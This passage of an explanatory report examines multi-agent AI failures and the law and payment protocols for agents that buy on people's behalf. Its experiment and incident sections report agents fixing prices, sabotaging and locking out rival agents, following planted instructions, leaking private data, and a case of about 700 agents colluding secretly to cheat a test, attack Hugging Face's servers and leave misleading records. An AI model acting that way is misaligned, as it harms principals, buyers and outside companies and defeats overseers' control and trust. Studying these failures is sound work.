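Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the paper, noted that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described experiments that produced all three kinds of failure.

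### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

The first experiment tested whether coordination helps at all. Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum where they could coordinate. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. Other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. These are the results for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time:

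| Method | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |
| Coordinating group | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |

The group appears three times as efficient as the independent agents, but it could search wherever flaws were easiest to find, while the independent agents had to search the core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that code. Within it, Anthropic judges the two methods roughly equal per token. The experiment doesn't show how well independent agents would have done with the same freedom, so the group's advantage may come more from choosing where to search than from communication between its agents.

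The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so using both methods may be worthwhile. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually outperform independent search. The choice of model mattered too, since a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building a game and sharing a queue

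When agents search for security flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others. To test work in which agents depend on each other, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether the agents formed their own teams, filled set roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive.

The models failed to cooperate in different ways. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the program, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. A company that only counted merged changes could not have told whether the agents were cooperating or avoiding each other.

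Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the program the same name. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray each other, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

This similarity is harmless in a file name, but it causes problems when agents compete for scarce resources. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began requesting a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. Asking more often might help one agent if the others didn't do the same. A shared forum might have helped here, so the problem was too little exchange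 between agents.

### Price fixing with and without messages

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers buy from the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers who compete only once undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding in the first round, with one writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

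A public board can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose four hotels can each provide a room for €60, and 100 travellers a night choose the cheapest. If every hotel charges €100, each sells 25 rooms and makes a profit of €1,000 a night. A hotel that cuts its price to €99 sells all 100 rooms and makes €3,900. But if its rivals see the cut on the board and respond the next day, and the price falls to cost, it makes nothing after that. By keeping its price at €100, it would have made €4,000 in four nights.

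With n sellers, sharing the profit beats taking it all once if the market lasts more than about n rounds. Collusion should therefore be harder with eight sellers than with three. Fast agents make collusion easier, because a hotel that cuts its price gains almost no extra guests if rivals can match the cut within a minute.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of it. For the version without messages, Anthropic doesn't report how far prices stayed above the wholesale price, which is the important figure. Nor does it report whether some models colluded more than others. The German petrol stations are better evidence that pricing software can raise prices without any conversation. Keeping agents' messages readable would not expose the problem in such a market,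 because there may be no messages.

Training may affect collusion as much as ability does. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

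### Evidence that only one agent holds

A group can also fail even when every member wants the right answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats for a family. All four know three advantages of the first flat and one of the second, and each also knows one more advantage of the second that the others don't. Each agent counts three advantages to two in favour of the first flat, but if they pooled what they knew, they would count five to three in favour of the second.

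Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems with this structure, including hiring and investment decisions, and ran 400 trials per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts all four agents had pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

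Groups of people make the same mistake. Members may never mention what only they know, or may mention it and then give way to the majority. A principal who holds all the facts can avoid this mistake by giving them to one agent. This isn't possible when the facts belong to several principals who don't want to share everything, so exchanges between organisations may be especially prone to the mistake.

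A related experiment tested the opposite error, believing reports too readily. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped enough to expose it. As that rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would reduce this error but make a group more likely to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact.

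### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work. In many runs, one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one gave up. With Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

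The truces are encouraging, but more capable models weren't always more restrained. Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly. If the server had been running a hotel's booking system, guests could have lost access even in a run counted as a truce.

A truce can also leave a principal without what they asked for. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version performed best. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their instructions. Nobody had authorised the agents to choose the language, even though a performance test is a sensible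 way to do so.

### Which failures shrank with stronger models

The experiments give a mixed picture of progress.

| Failure | Change with newer or stronger models |
|---|---|
| Conflicting changes to shared code | Fewer, though some models mostly avoided sharing files |
| Believing a liar | Less common |
| Overlooking evidence that one agent holds | Much less common with Mythos 5, but still about 15% of trials |
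| Fighting over one job | Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, sometimes after using force |
| Making the same bad choice at once | No published comparison |
| Fixing prices | No published comparison |

Miscoordination became less common, as Hammond and colleagues expected. Conflict also ended better with Mythos 5, although they had warned that conflict could get worse. But this was only one kind of conflict, and the agents had no money or property of their own to lose by making peace.

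The evidence on whether models can collude is older and indirect. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which one model tried to hide a message from an equally capable overseer. GPT-2 could not do this, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. Better communication should help agents reach useful agreements, but it may also help them hide harmful ones.

### Two weeks with live agents

All of these experiments had a fixed task. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a much looser setting in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with lasting memory, email and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

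The first version of the paper *Agents of Chaos* (2026) described a runaway exchange in which two agents, Ash and Flux, reportedly talked for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The current version corrects the duration to about an hour on 8 February and states that the agents stopped the exchange themselves. The correction gives no token count. The project keeps a page of suggested corrections based on the agents' logs, so a check of those logs probably revealed the mistake.

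A researcher who owned neither agent had started the exchange by telling each to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a further question. The agents then designed a system for coordinating with each other, which nobody had asked for. The test was meant to reproduce an earlier conversation that had alarmed the agents' owner so much that he shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages in that earlier conversation, so it was not a loop.

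Even the original figure of 60,000 tokens was a small waste, since that many would easily fit in a single context window. Runaway work can use far more tokens. The developer Armin Ronacher let a model manage its own work and create subagents, and reports that it used about 4 billion tokens in 35 hours and delivered nothing of value. A single agent can also start runaway work. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

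Most of the other failures involved one agent and one person. Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Another agent disclosed its owner's social security and bank account numbers. Ash also wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but the email containing the secret remained on the provider's server.

A few failures did depend on other agents. Flux once mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and began publishing its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. More seriously, a researcher planted harmful instructions in a document that Ash treated as its rules. Ash followed them about half the time and, without being asked, shared the document with another agent.

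### Safe behaviour in the same study

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash refused more than 14 variations of a request to spread a malicious message or produce prohibited content. It also refused to forge an email's sender, and another agent, Jarvis, refused to alter stored emails. Both continued to refuse when researchers persisted.

Agents sometimes made each other more useful or more careful. Doug had learned to download research papers and helped Mira do the same on a differently configured machine. Later, Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both agents and warned Mira, which promised to stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory, so Mira might not have kept the promise in a later conversation.

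Two agents can also agree for the same bad reason. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email. But they confirmed their conclusion by asking over Discord whether the account was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account.

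The study can't show how often any of this would happen, because Shapira and colleagues invited people to attack the agents and didn't document every failed attempt. They also ignored the agent software's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. They set out only to show that these failures are possible in a realistic setting, and their results do show that.

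### Incidents outside experiments

In the most serious recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a very difficult security test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's servers, a number OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help each other cheat on the test.

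The agents often recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task. One decided to continue partly because it saw "peers doing it". Only a handful considered telling OpenAI about the secret coordination, and none did. Agents sometimes restrained each other. For example, one proposed contacting a real person but dropped the idea after another objected. Agents also left misleading entries in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, so the written record was not fully reliable.

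Anderson argues that the agents had probably started to misbehave before they met, because they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group then gave them better ways to cheat and a justification for continuing. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents together pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents.

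In this unusual test, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse security tasks. An ordinary shopping assistant doesn't have the same abilities or freedom. But the agents had been told to work alone, so a company can't assume that agents will stay separate just because it never meant them to meet.

Anderson discusses two other cases. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, and copies of the model coordinated across test runs. In the second case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage. Each agent's share of the work looked harmless, and Anthropic's safeguards failed to detect the overall operation. People directed the operation, so the agents weren't colluding on their own, but the case supports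 Anderson's broader argument that a group can be dangerous even if each member looks safe.

Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. Anderson acknowledges that the OpenAI case offers limited support for this. The agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but even a group of 1,200 remained focused on getting the answers to a test.

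### What a single agent would have done anyway

One way to identify a true group failure is to imagine the same task with the same information and tools but only one agent.

| Failure | With one agent |
|---|---|
| Overlooking evidence that one member holds | Almost disappears |
| Fixing prices | Disappears, because it takes at least two sellers |
| Fighting over a server or flooding a queue | Disappears |
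| Leaking emails or wiping an email setup | Remains |
| Starting a program that never stops | Remains |
| Cheating on OpenAI's test | Probably remains, with less success |

Even a failure that requires several agents may not be caused by the messages between them. The three agents on one server began sabotaging each other because they had incompatible instructions and access to the same machine, and they resolved the conflict by talking. The agents that flooded the queue had no way to talk to each other. Banning messages between agents would not have helped in either case.

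The exchange itself contributed to the harm when Ash passed on its planted rules, when Doug and Mira mistook agreement for proof, and when OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. But Papadopoulos and colleagues, whom Anderson cites too, studied how bad ideas spread from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce for now.

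### How far the laboratory results carry over

The experiments probably exaggerate how similarly agents will behave. In each of its groups, Anthropic mostly used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and it expects agents in real use to vary more. That should make it rarer for thousands of agents to make the same mistake at once. But variety can cause failures too, as happened when the two driving models had learned different rules. And because many companies build their agents on the same few models, agents from different companies may still behave alike.

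The researchers also created the conditions for trouble by giving agents contradictory instructions, a private channel or a lying scout. Their percentages therefore measure what happens under those conditions, and nobody seems to have measured how often the conditions arise in ordinary business. Contradictory instructions may be fairly common, since Anthropic got the idea for that experiment from a real case.

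A single exchange between the traveller's assistant and a hotel's agent differs greatly from most of these settings. The two agents don't share a server, and they can change a date without recruiting other agents. The leaks in *Agents of Chaos* are more relevant, because the hotel's agent may learn things about the traveller that she never meant to reveal. Price fixing is also relevant, and it could happen without involving her assistant. The assistant could compare every hotel in town and correctly report that none was cheaper, and she would have no reason to suspect that the hotels' agents had stopped competing.

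## Who authorises the deal and who is bound by it

However the price is set, the seller needs to know that the buyer's agent had permission to accept it. A2A has no standard field for showing this permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, partly addresses this with mandates, signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, is now taking over the work of making AP2 a formal standard.

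### A purchase made while the buyer is asleep

Suppose Nora wants a certain model of phone, in black or blue, from either of two shops, for at most $500. Neither shop sells it that cheaply today, so she leaves the task with her agent and goes to bed.

Before she goes, her agent writes two drafts, following the steps in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The open Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy and where. The open Payment Mandate limits how much it may spend and which card it may use. They are "open" because nobody has fixed the purchase yet. The agent can't collect her approval in its own chat. It has to pass the drafts to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, where Nora reads them and confirms with, for example, a fingerprint. The core of her Checkout Mandate might look like this:

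```json
{"vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
 "constraints": [
  {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
   "allowed": [{"name": "Quay Phones"}, {"name": "Mill Street Mobile"}]},
  {"type": "checkout.line_items",
   "items": [{"id": "phone-choices", "quantity": 1,
     "acceptable_items": [
       {"id": "PH7-BLACK", "title": "Phone 7, black"},
       {"id": "PH7-BLUE", "title": "Phone 7, blue"}]}]}]}
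```

The full record also holds the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use the record, and usually an expiry time. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys a pair of gold trainers for $199. The permission lasts an hour and the agent uses it after 19 seconds, but Nora's permission would have to last all night.

At three in the morning, Quay Phones cuts its price to $480. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the phone, the price and terms such as the returns policy. This signature commits the shop to fulfilling the order. The agent then signs "closed" versions of both mandates with its own key. Both are tied to a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different cart.

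| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| The credential provider (such as Nora's bank) and sometimes the card network | Valid signatures, and a payment within the limits Nora approved |
| The shop | The same cart that it signed, with a phone and a shop that Nora allowed |
| The shop's payment processor | A payment token (a stand-in for the card details) issued for this cart |

All these checks have to run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model. The bank and the network see the amount but needn't see the phone, because they can work from the hash. If the agent had tried to pay $900, breaking its budget as some agents did in the bargaining trials, the bank should have refused.

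The limits work only for things Nora can list. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for a Checkout Mandate, on merchants and on items, so the agent would have to list every acceptable ticket in advance or use a kind of limit that somebody else had defined. If a request is too vague, the merchant can refuse to go ahead until the user comes back and approves the actual cart.

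Another rule forbids the agent from reusing a mandate until it receives a rejection of its first attempt. The rule is meant to stop the agent from buying two phones with one permission. But it relies on the agent to comply, and the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful bank would keep its own list of used mandates.

### Disputes that the records can settle

Together, the mandates and the signed receipts show what Nora approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted.

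| Complaint | What the records can show |
|---|---|
| The agent bought from a shop Nora hadn't allowed | Whether the shop was on her list |
| The shop charged more than it had agreed | The signed price and the authorised payment |
| Nora never approved any purchase | Whether somebody with the right key signed |
| The agent misunderstood what she wanted | The text she approved, but not what she had asked for |
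| The phone arrived broken or not at all | What the shop promised, but not what it sent |
| The shop's agent promised a free case in the chat | Nothing, unless the checkout lists the case |

The third row is weaker than it looks. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after Nora confirms, and it may also run the trusted surface. The company is a fairly neutral witness if Nora has a dispute with the shop, but its signature proves little if she claims that the company's own screen misled her. A signed Agent Card has the same weakness.

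UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using mandates with a related online checkout standard, says the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds. Neither protects Nora from a poor choice within her limits. If the other shop was selling the phone for $430, the records would still show a valid purchase at $480.

AP2 also leaves others to decide how long companies must keep the records and who wins a dispute, and it has no automatic way to fetch a Checkout Mandate from the shop. It doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to a second agent, and A2A already does not preserve who asked for what in that kind of chain.

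### Small payments between agents

A version 0.2 Checkout Mandate covers a single checkout, which suits buying a phone but not an agent that buys 5,000 small pieces of data from different websites. On 10 June 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for this second kind of spending. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays for a website's data piece by piece. In Mastercard's example, someone opening a flower shop tells an agent to set up its website, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images. The service can identify agents, apply controls and guarantee that the seller receives the money, whether the agent pays by card or in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency), according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*.

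There don't seem to be any public figures on how many agents use the service or how much they spend.

When an agent makes many small payments, the principal needs to cap the total. A rule that blocks any single payment above a dollar would not stop 5,000 purchases at two cents each, which add up to $100. The principal probably needs to cap the rate as well, since an agent stuck in a loop could spend the whole budget before anyone notices. Guaranteed settlement reassures sellers, but if the data turns out to be worthless, the buyer may have to seek thousands of tiny refunds.

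### Section 14 and the $900 phone

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, already covers the basic case of agents that make deals on people's behalf. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what the agents did or the terms they reached. Anthropic was therefore only partly right when it concluded after Project Deal that the legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet, a conclusion that Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* put in its headline.

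Under Section 14, a party can't avoid a contract just because no person reviewed it, but the section doesn't settle who is bound by that contract. The statute's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold the person who uses a tool generally responsible for the results. The drafters also considered programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

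Suppose Nora's agent ignores her limit and writes to the shop's agent, "We have a deal at $900." Stanford HAI's iPhone example is much the same. AP2 would block the payment, but the shop could argue that the agents had already made a contract in their messages and that Nora owes it the money.

If the shop didn't know about the $500 limit, it probably has the better argument, because Nora chose the tool and sent it to negotiate. The result would probably be the same if she had sent a human representative, since a principal who lets a representative appear to have full authority is generally bound by the deal, even if the principal had privately forbidden it. This is only an analogy, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, classes computer programs as instruments of their users and not as agents in the legal sense.

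Small changes to the facts could alter the outcome:

| Change to the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The shop required a valid mandate before any sale | Nora can argue that the messages were only negotiation |
| Her agent had told the shop about the $500 limit | The shop had a reason to doubt the acceptance |
| The agreed price was $9,000 for a $1,000 phone | The mistake was obvious, so a court may well cancel the deal |
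| The shop's agent used prompt injection to get the agreement | Nora can argue fraud |

The second change helps her less than one might expect. Buyers often name a limit and then go above it, so the shop could say it thought the $500 was a bargaining move. A signed limit would be much harder to dismiss, but AP2 puts the spending limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the bank and the payment processor. This helps Nora bargain, because the shop doesn't learn her highest price. However, it also lets the shop truthfully say it didn't know her limit.

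Even if Nora is bound, she may not owe the full $900. If she refuses the phone and the shop sells it to someone else for $850, the shop can normally claim the $50 difference plus its costs.

### The rule on errors

Section 10 of UETA covers errors, but it was written for human typing mistakes. Suppose Nora orders a phone herself from a shop's automated system and enters 11 instead of 1. She can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the phones, and not have used or benefited from them. This is one reason web shops show a confirmation page.

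The rule covers an error made by an individual who deals with somebody else's electronic agent. In the $900 case, Nora's agent made the error and no individual took part in the deal, so the part of section 10 that protects individuals probably doesn't help her. Another part might help if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and the shop skipped it. A shop that had signed up to AP2 and didn't check the mandate might be in that position. However, the section applies to errors in transmission, and an agent's bad decision may not count as one.

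Under the ordinary law of mistake, when only one side is mistaken, a court will usually cancel the contract only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A price of $900 for a phone that normally costs $1,000 wouldn't give the buyer reason to suspect a mistake.

It's also unclear whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer who benefited had known or believed when writing the program, and it let the contracts stand. That test suits a trading program with fixed rules, but nobody who builds a shop's agent on a language model can foresee each reply. A court might instead ask what information the agent had, such as the message in which Nora's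 agent mentioned $500.

### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, dealt with this problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

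However, under article 8 the other party can't rely on an action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

Nora could have difficulty with both conditions. Researchers have published the rates at which agents go over budget, so a shop could argue that she should have expected an occasional overspend. She would reply that ordinary customers don't read such studies and that she had set a clear limit. For the second condition, she again needs something that put the shop on notice. The model law makes the question clearer than UETA does, but it would probably give the same answer here. It also has no force until a country enacts it.

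A consumer may not need any of these arguments. In the European Union, consumers can generally return goods bought online from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. Such a right would solve Nora's problem more cheaply than a lawsuit, but it wouldn't help a company whose purchasing agent had overspent.

Sellers are in a similar position when their own agents make mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a small-claims decision about misleading information and doesn't bind other courts, but a hotel whose agent waives a fee without permission could expect a similar ruling.

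No court seems to have ruled yet on a language-model agent that exceeded its principal's spending limit. It is also unclear whether Nora could recover the extra $400 from the company that made her agent. She would have to show that the company broke its contract with her or was careless, and its terms of service may exclude most such claims.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Section 14 also covers terms that no individual has read, so an agent could bind its principal to a clause about courts or arbitration that the two never discussed. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves disputes outside court, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. They say that deals between two agents today typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear way to seek redress, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra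 Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*.

The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the aim as making legal terms discoverable, verifiable and connected to the transaction. For Nora's phone, this would mean her agent could find the shop's terms before agreeing to anything, and both sides could later prove which version applied, even if the shop changed its returns policy the next morning.

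AP2 and the Legal Context Protocol therefore cover different parts of the same deal. A mandate is evidence that Nora allowed a purchase, and the legal terms determine where and how she can complain about it. The terms don't show whether she had authorised $900. They also don't make a complaint affordable, and few people would go to arbitration over $400 unless it were very cheap.

*AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, which cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028. The forecast covers the whole market and doesn't measure how many people use the protocol. The American Arbitration Association has an interest in contracts that name an arbitrator, so businesses should check which forum the terms choose and what it charges.

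### What an agent owes the other side

A deal can be legally binding and still be the product of sharp practice. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, and 凤凰网科技 summarise the report, which relied on unnamed people who knew of the company's thinking. According to the report, Anthropic was working on norms for models that negotiate with each other, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of its counterpart without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

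Lawyers are a useful model. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer owes loyalty to the client and may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone else. Statements about what price a client would accept don't normally count as material facts in a negotiation. By this standard, Nora's agent could conceal her $500 or even bluff about it, but the shop's agent couldn't describe a repaired phone as new. An AI company might reasonably ban bluffing too, since its agents may conduct millions of negotiations, and if they bluffed, other agents would soon learn to distrust everything they wrote.

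A duty to make the outcome fair goes further, and lawyers generally have no such duty. Anthropic's book-swapping experiment gives some idea of how much principals would lose if their agents had one. According to Colliander, 201 employees took part, and Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus improved results by six times as much. Some cooperative agents took a book that their principal had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

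The concessions were small, which is an argument for considerate agents, at least among colleagues swapping books. But the agents were giving up something that belonged to their principals. This is generous if the principal agreed to it in advance, but an agent that does it without the principal's knowledge isn't fully loyal. The signed document that Anthropic explored could settle this by having the user state whether the agent may give up something to help the other side. It could also list the decisions on which the agent must check with the user.

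The law can require human intermediaries to be loyal to their clients. American stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price for their clients and pass a licensing exam. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest a similar certificate for agents, with an added test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test makes sense, because people in the book experiment lost more from being misunderstood than from bad trading.

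How suspicious an agent should be depends on what it can verify. Nora's agent doesn't need to trust the shop's agent about the price, because the signed checkout will show it. It should be wary of unsupported claims about the battery and of requests for her highest price. An agent in Vaccaro's negotiation trials used prompt injection to try to extract private information, so some caution is justified even when the other agent seems friendly.

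### Whether a business may refuse a customer's agent

All of this assumes that the shop will deal with Nora's agent. Amazon refused to deal with an agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent is built into Perplexity's browser, Comet, and can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise the company's AI products, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

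In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's site while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the customers' permission irrelevant because Amazon had not given its own. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses the site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions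 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) also notes the judges' concern that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September, so the assistant can keep shopping. The underlying lawsuit is back in the district court, where Amazon could still win on other grounds.

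Amazon mainly argues that a website's owner should set the terms on which powerful and possibly destructive agents may enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon could also lose money because agents skip its advertisements, which earned it about $68.6 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures cited in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that backed the rehearing, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

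Perplexity argued that a win for Amazon would let any platform shut out any outside agent, whatever users wanted. The appeal judges were sympathetic and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, two civil liberties groups, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

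Each side has a point about a different kind of refusal. A shop has good reason to insist that an agent identify itself and keep its requests to a reasonable rate, because otherwise it can't tell a customer's assistant from an attack. Excluding an agent because it ignores advertisements mainly protects the shop's income and leaves the customer worse off. But a label identifying the agent makes both kinds of exclusion equally easy, which may be why Perplexity refused to use one.

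The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and their reasoning relied on the software running on the user's own computer. A court might rule differently on an assistant that runs in the cloud and contacts a shop from its developer's servers. The ruling also gives no agent a right to service. Under A2A, a hotel can still refuse to give an assistant a login.

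Amazon can also still regulate its customers through its terms of service, as the judges noted in a footnote. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, who may now be the ones Amazon can sue. He sees no easy answer, because website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more than they need. Amazon is probably more likely to close the account of someone like Nora than to sue her.

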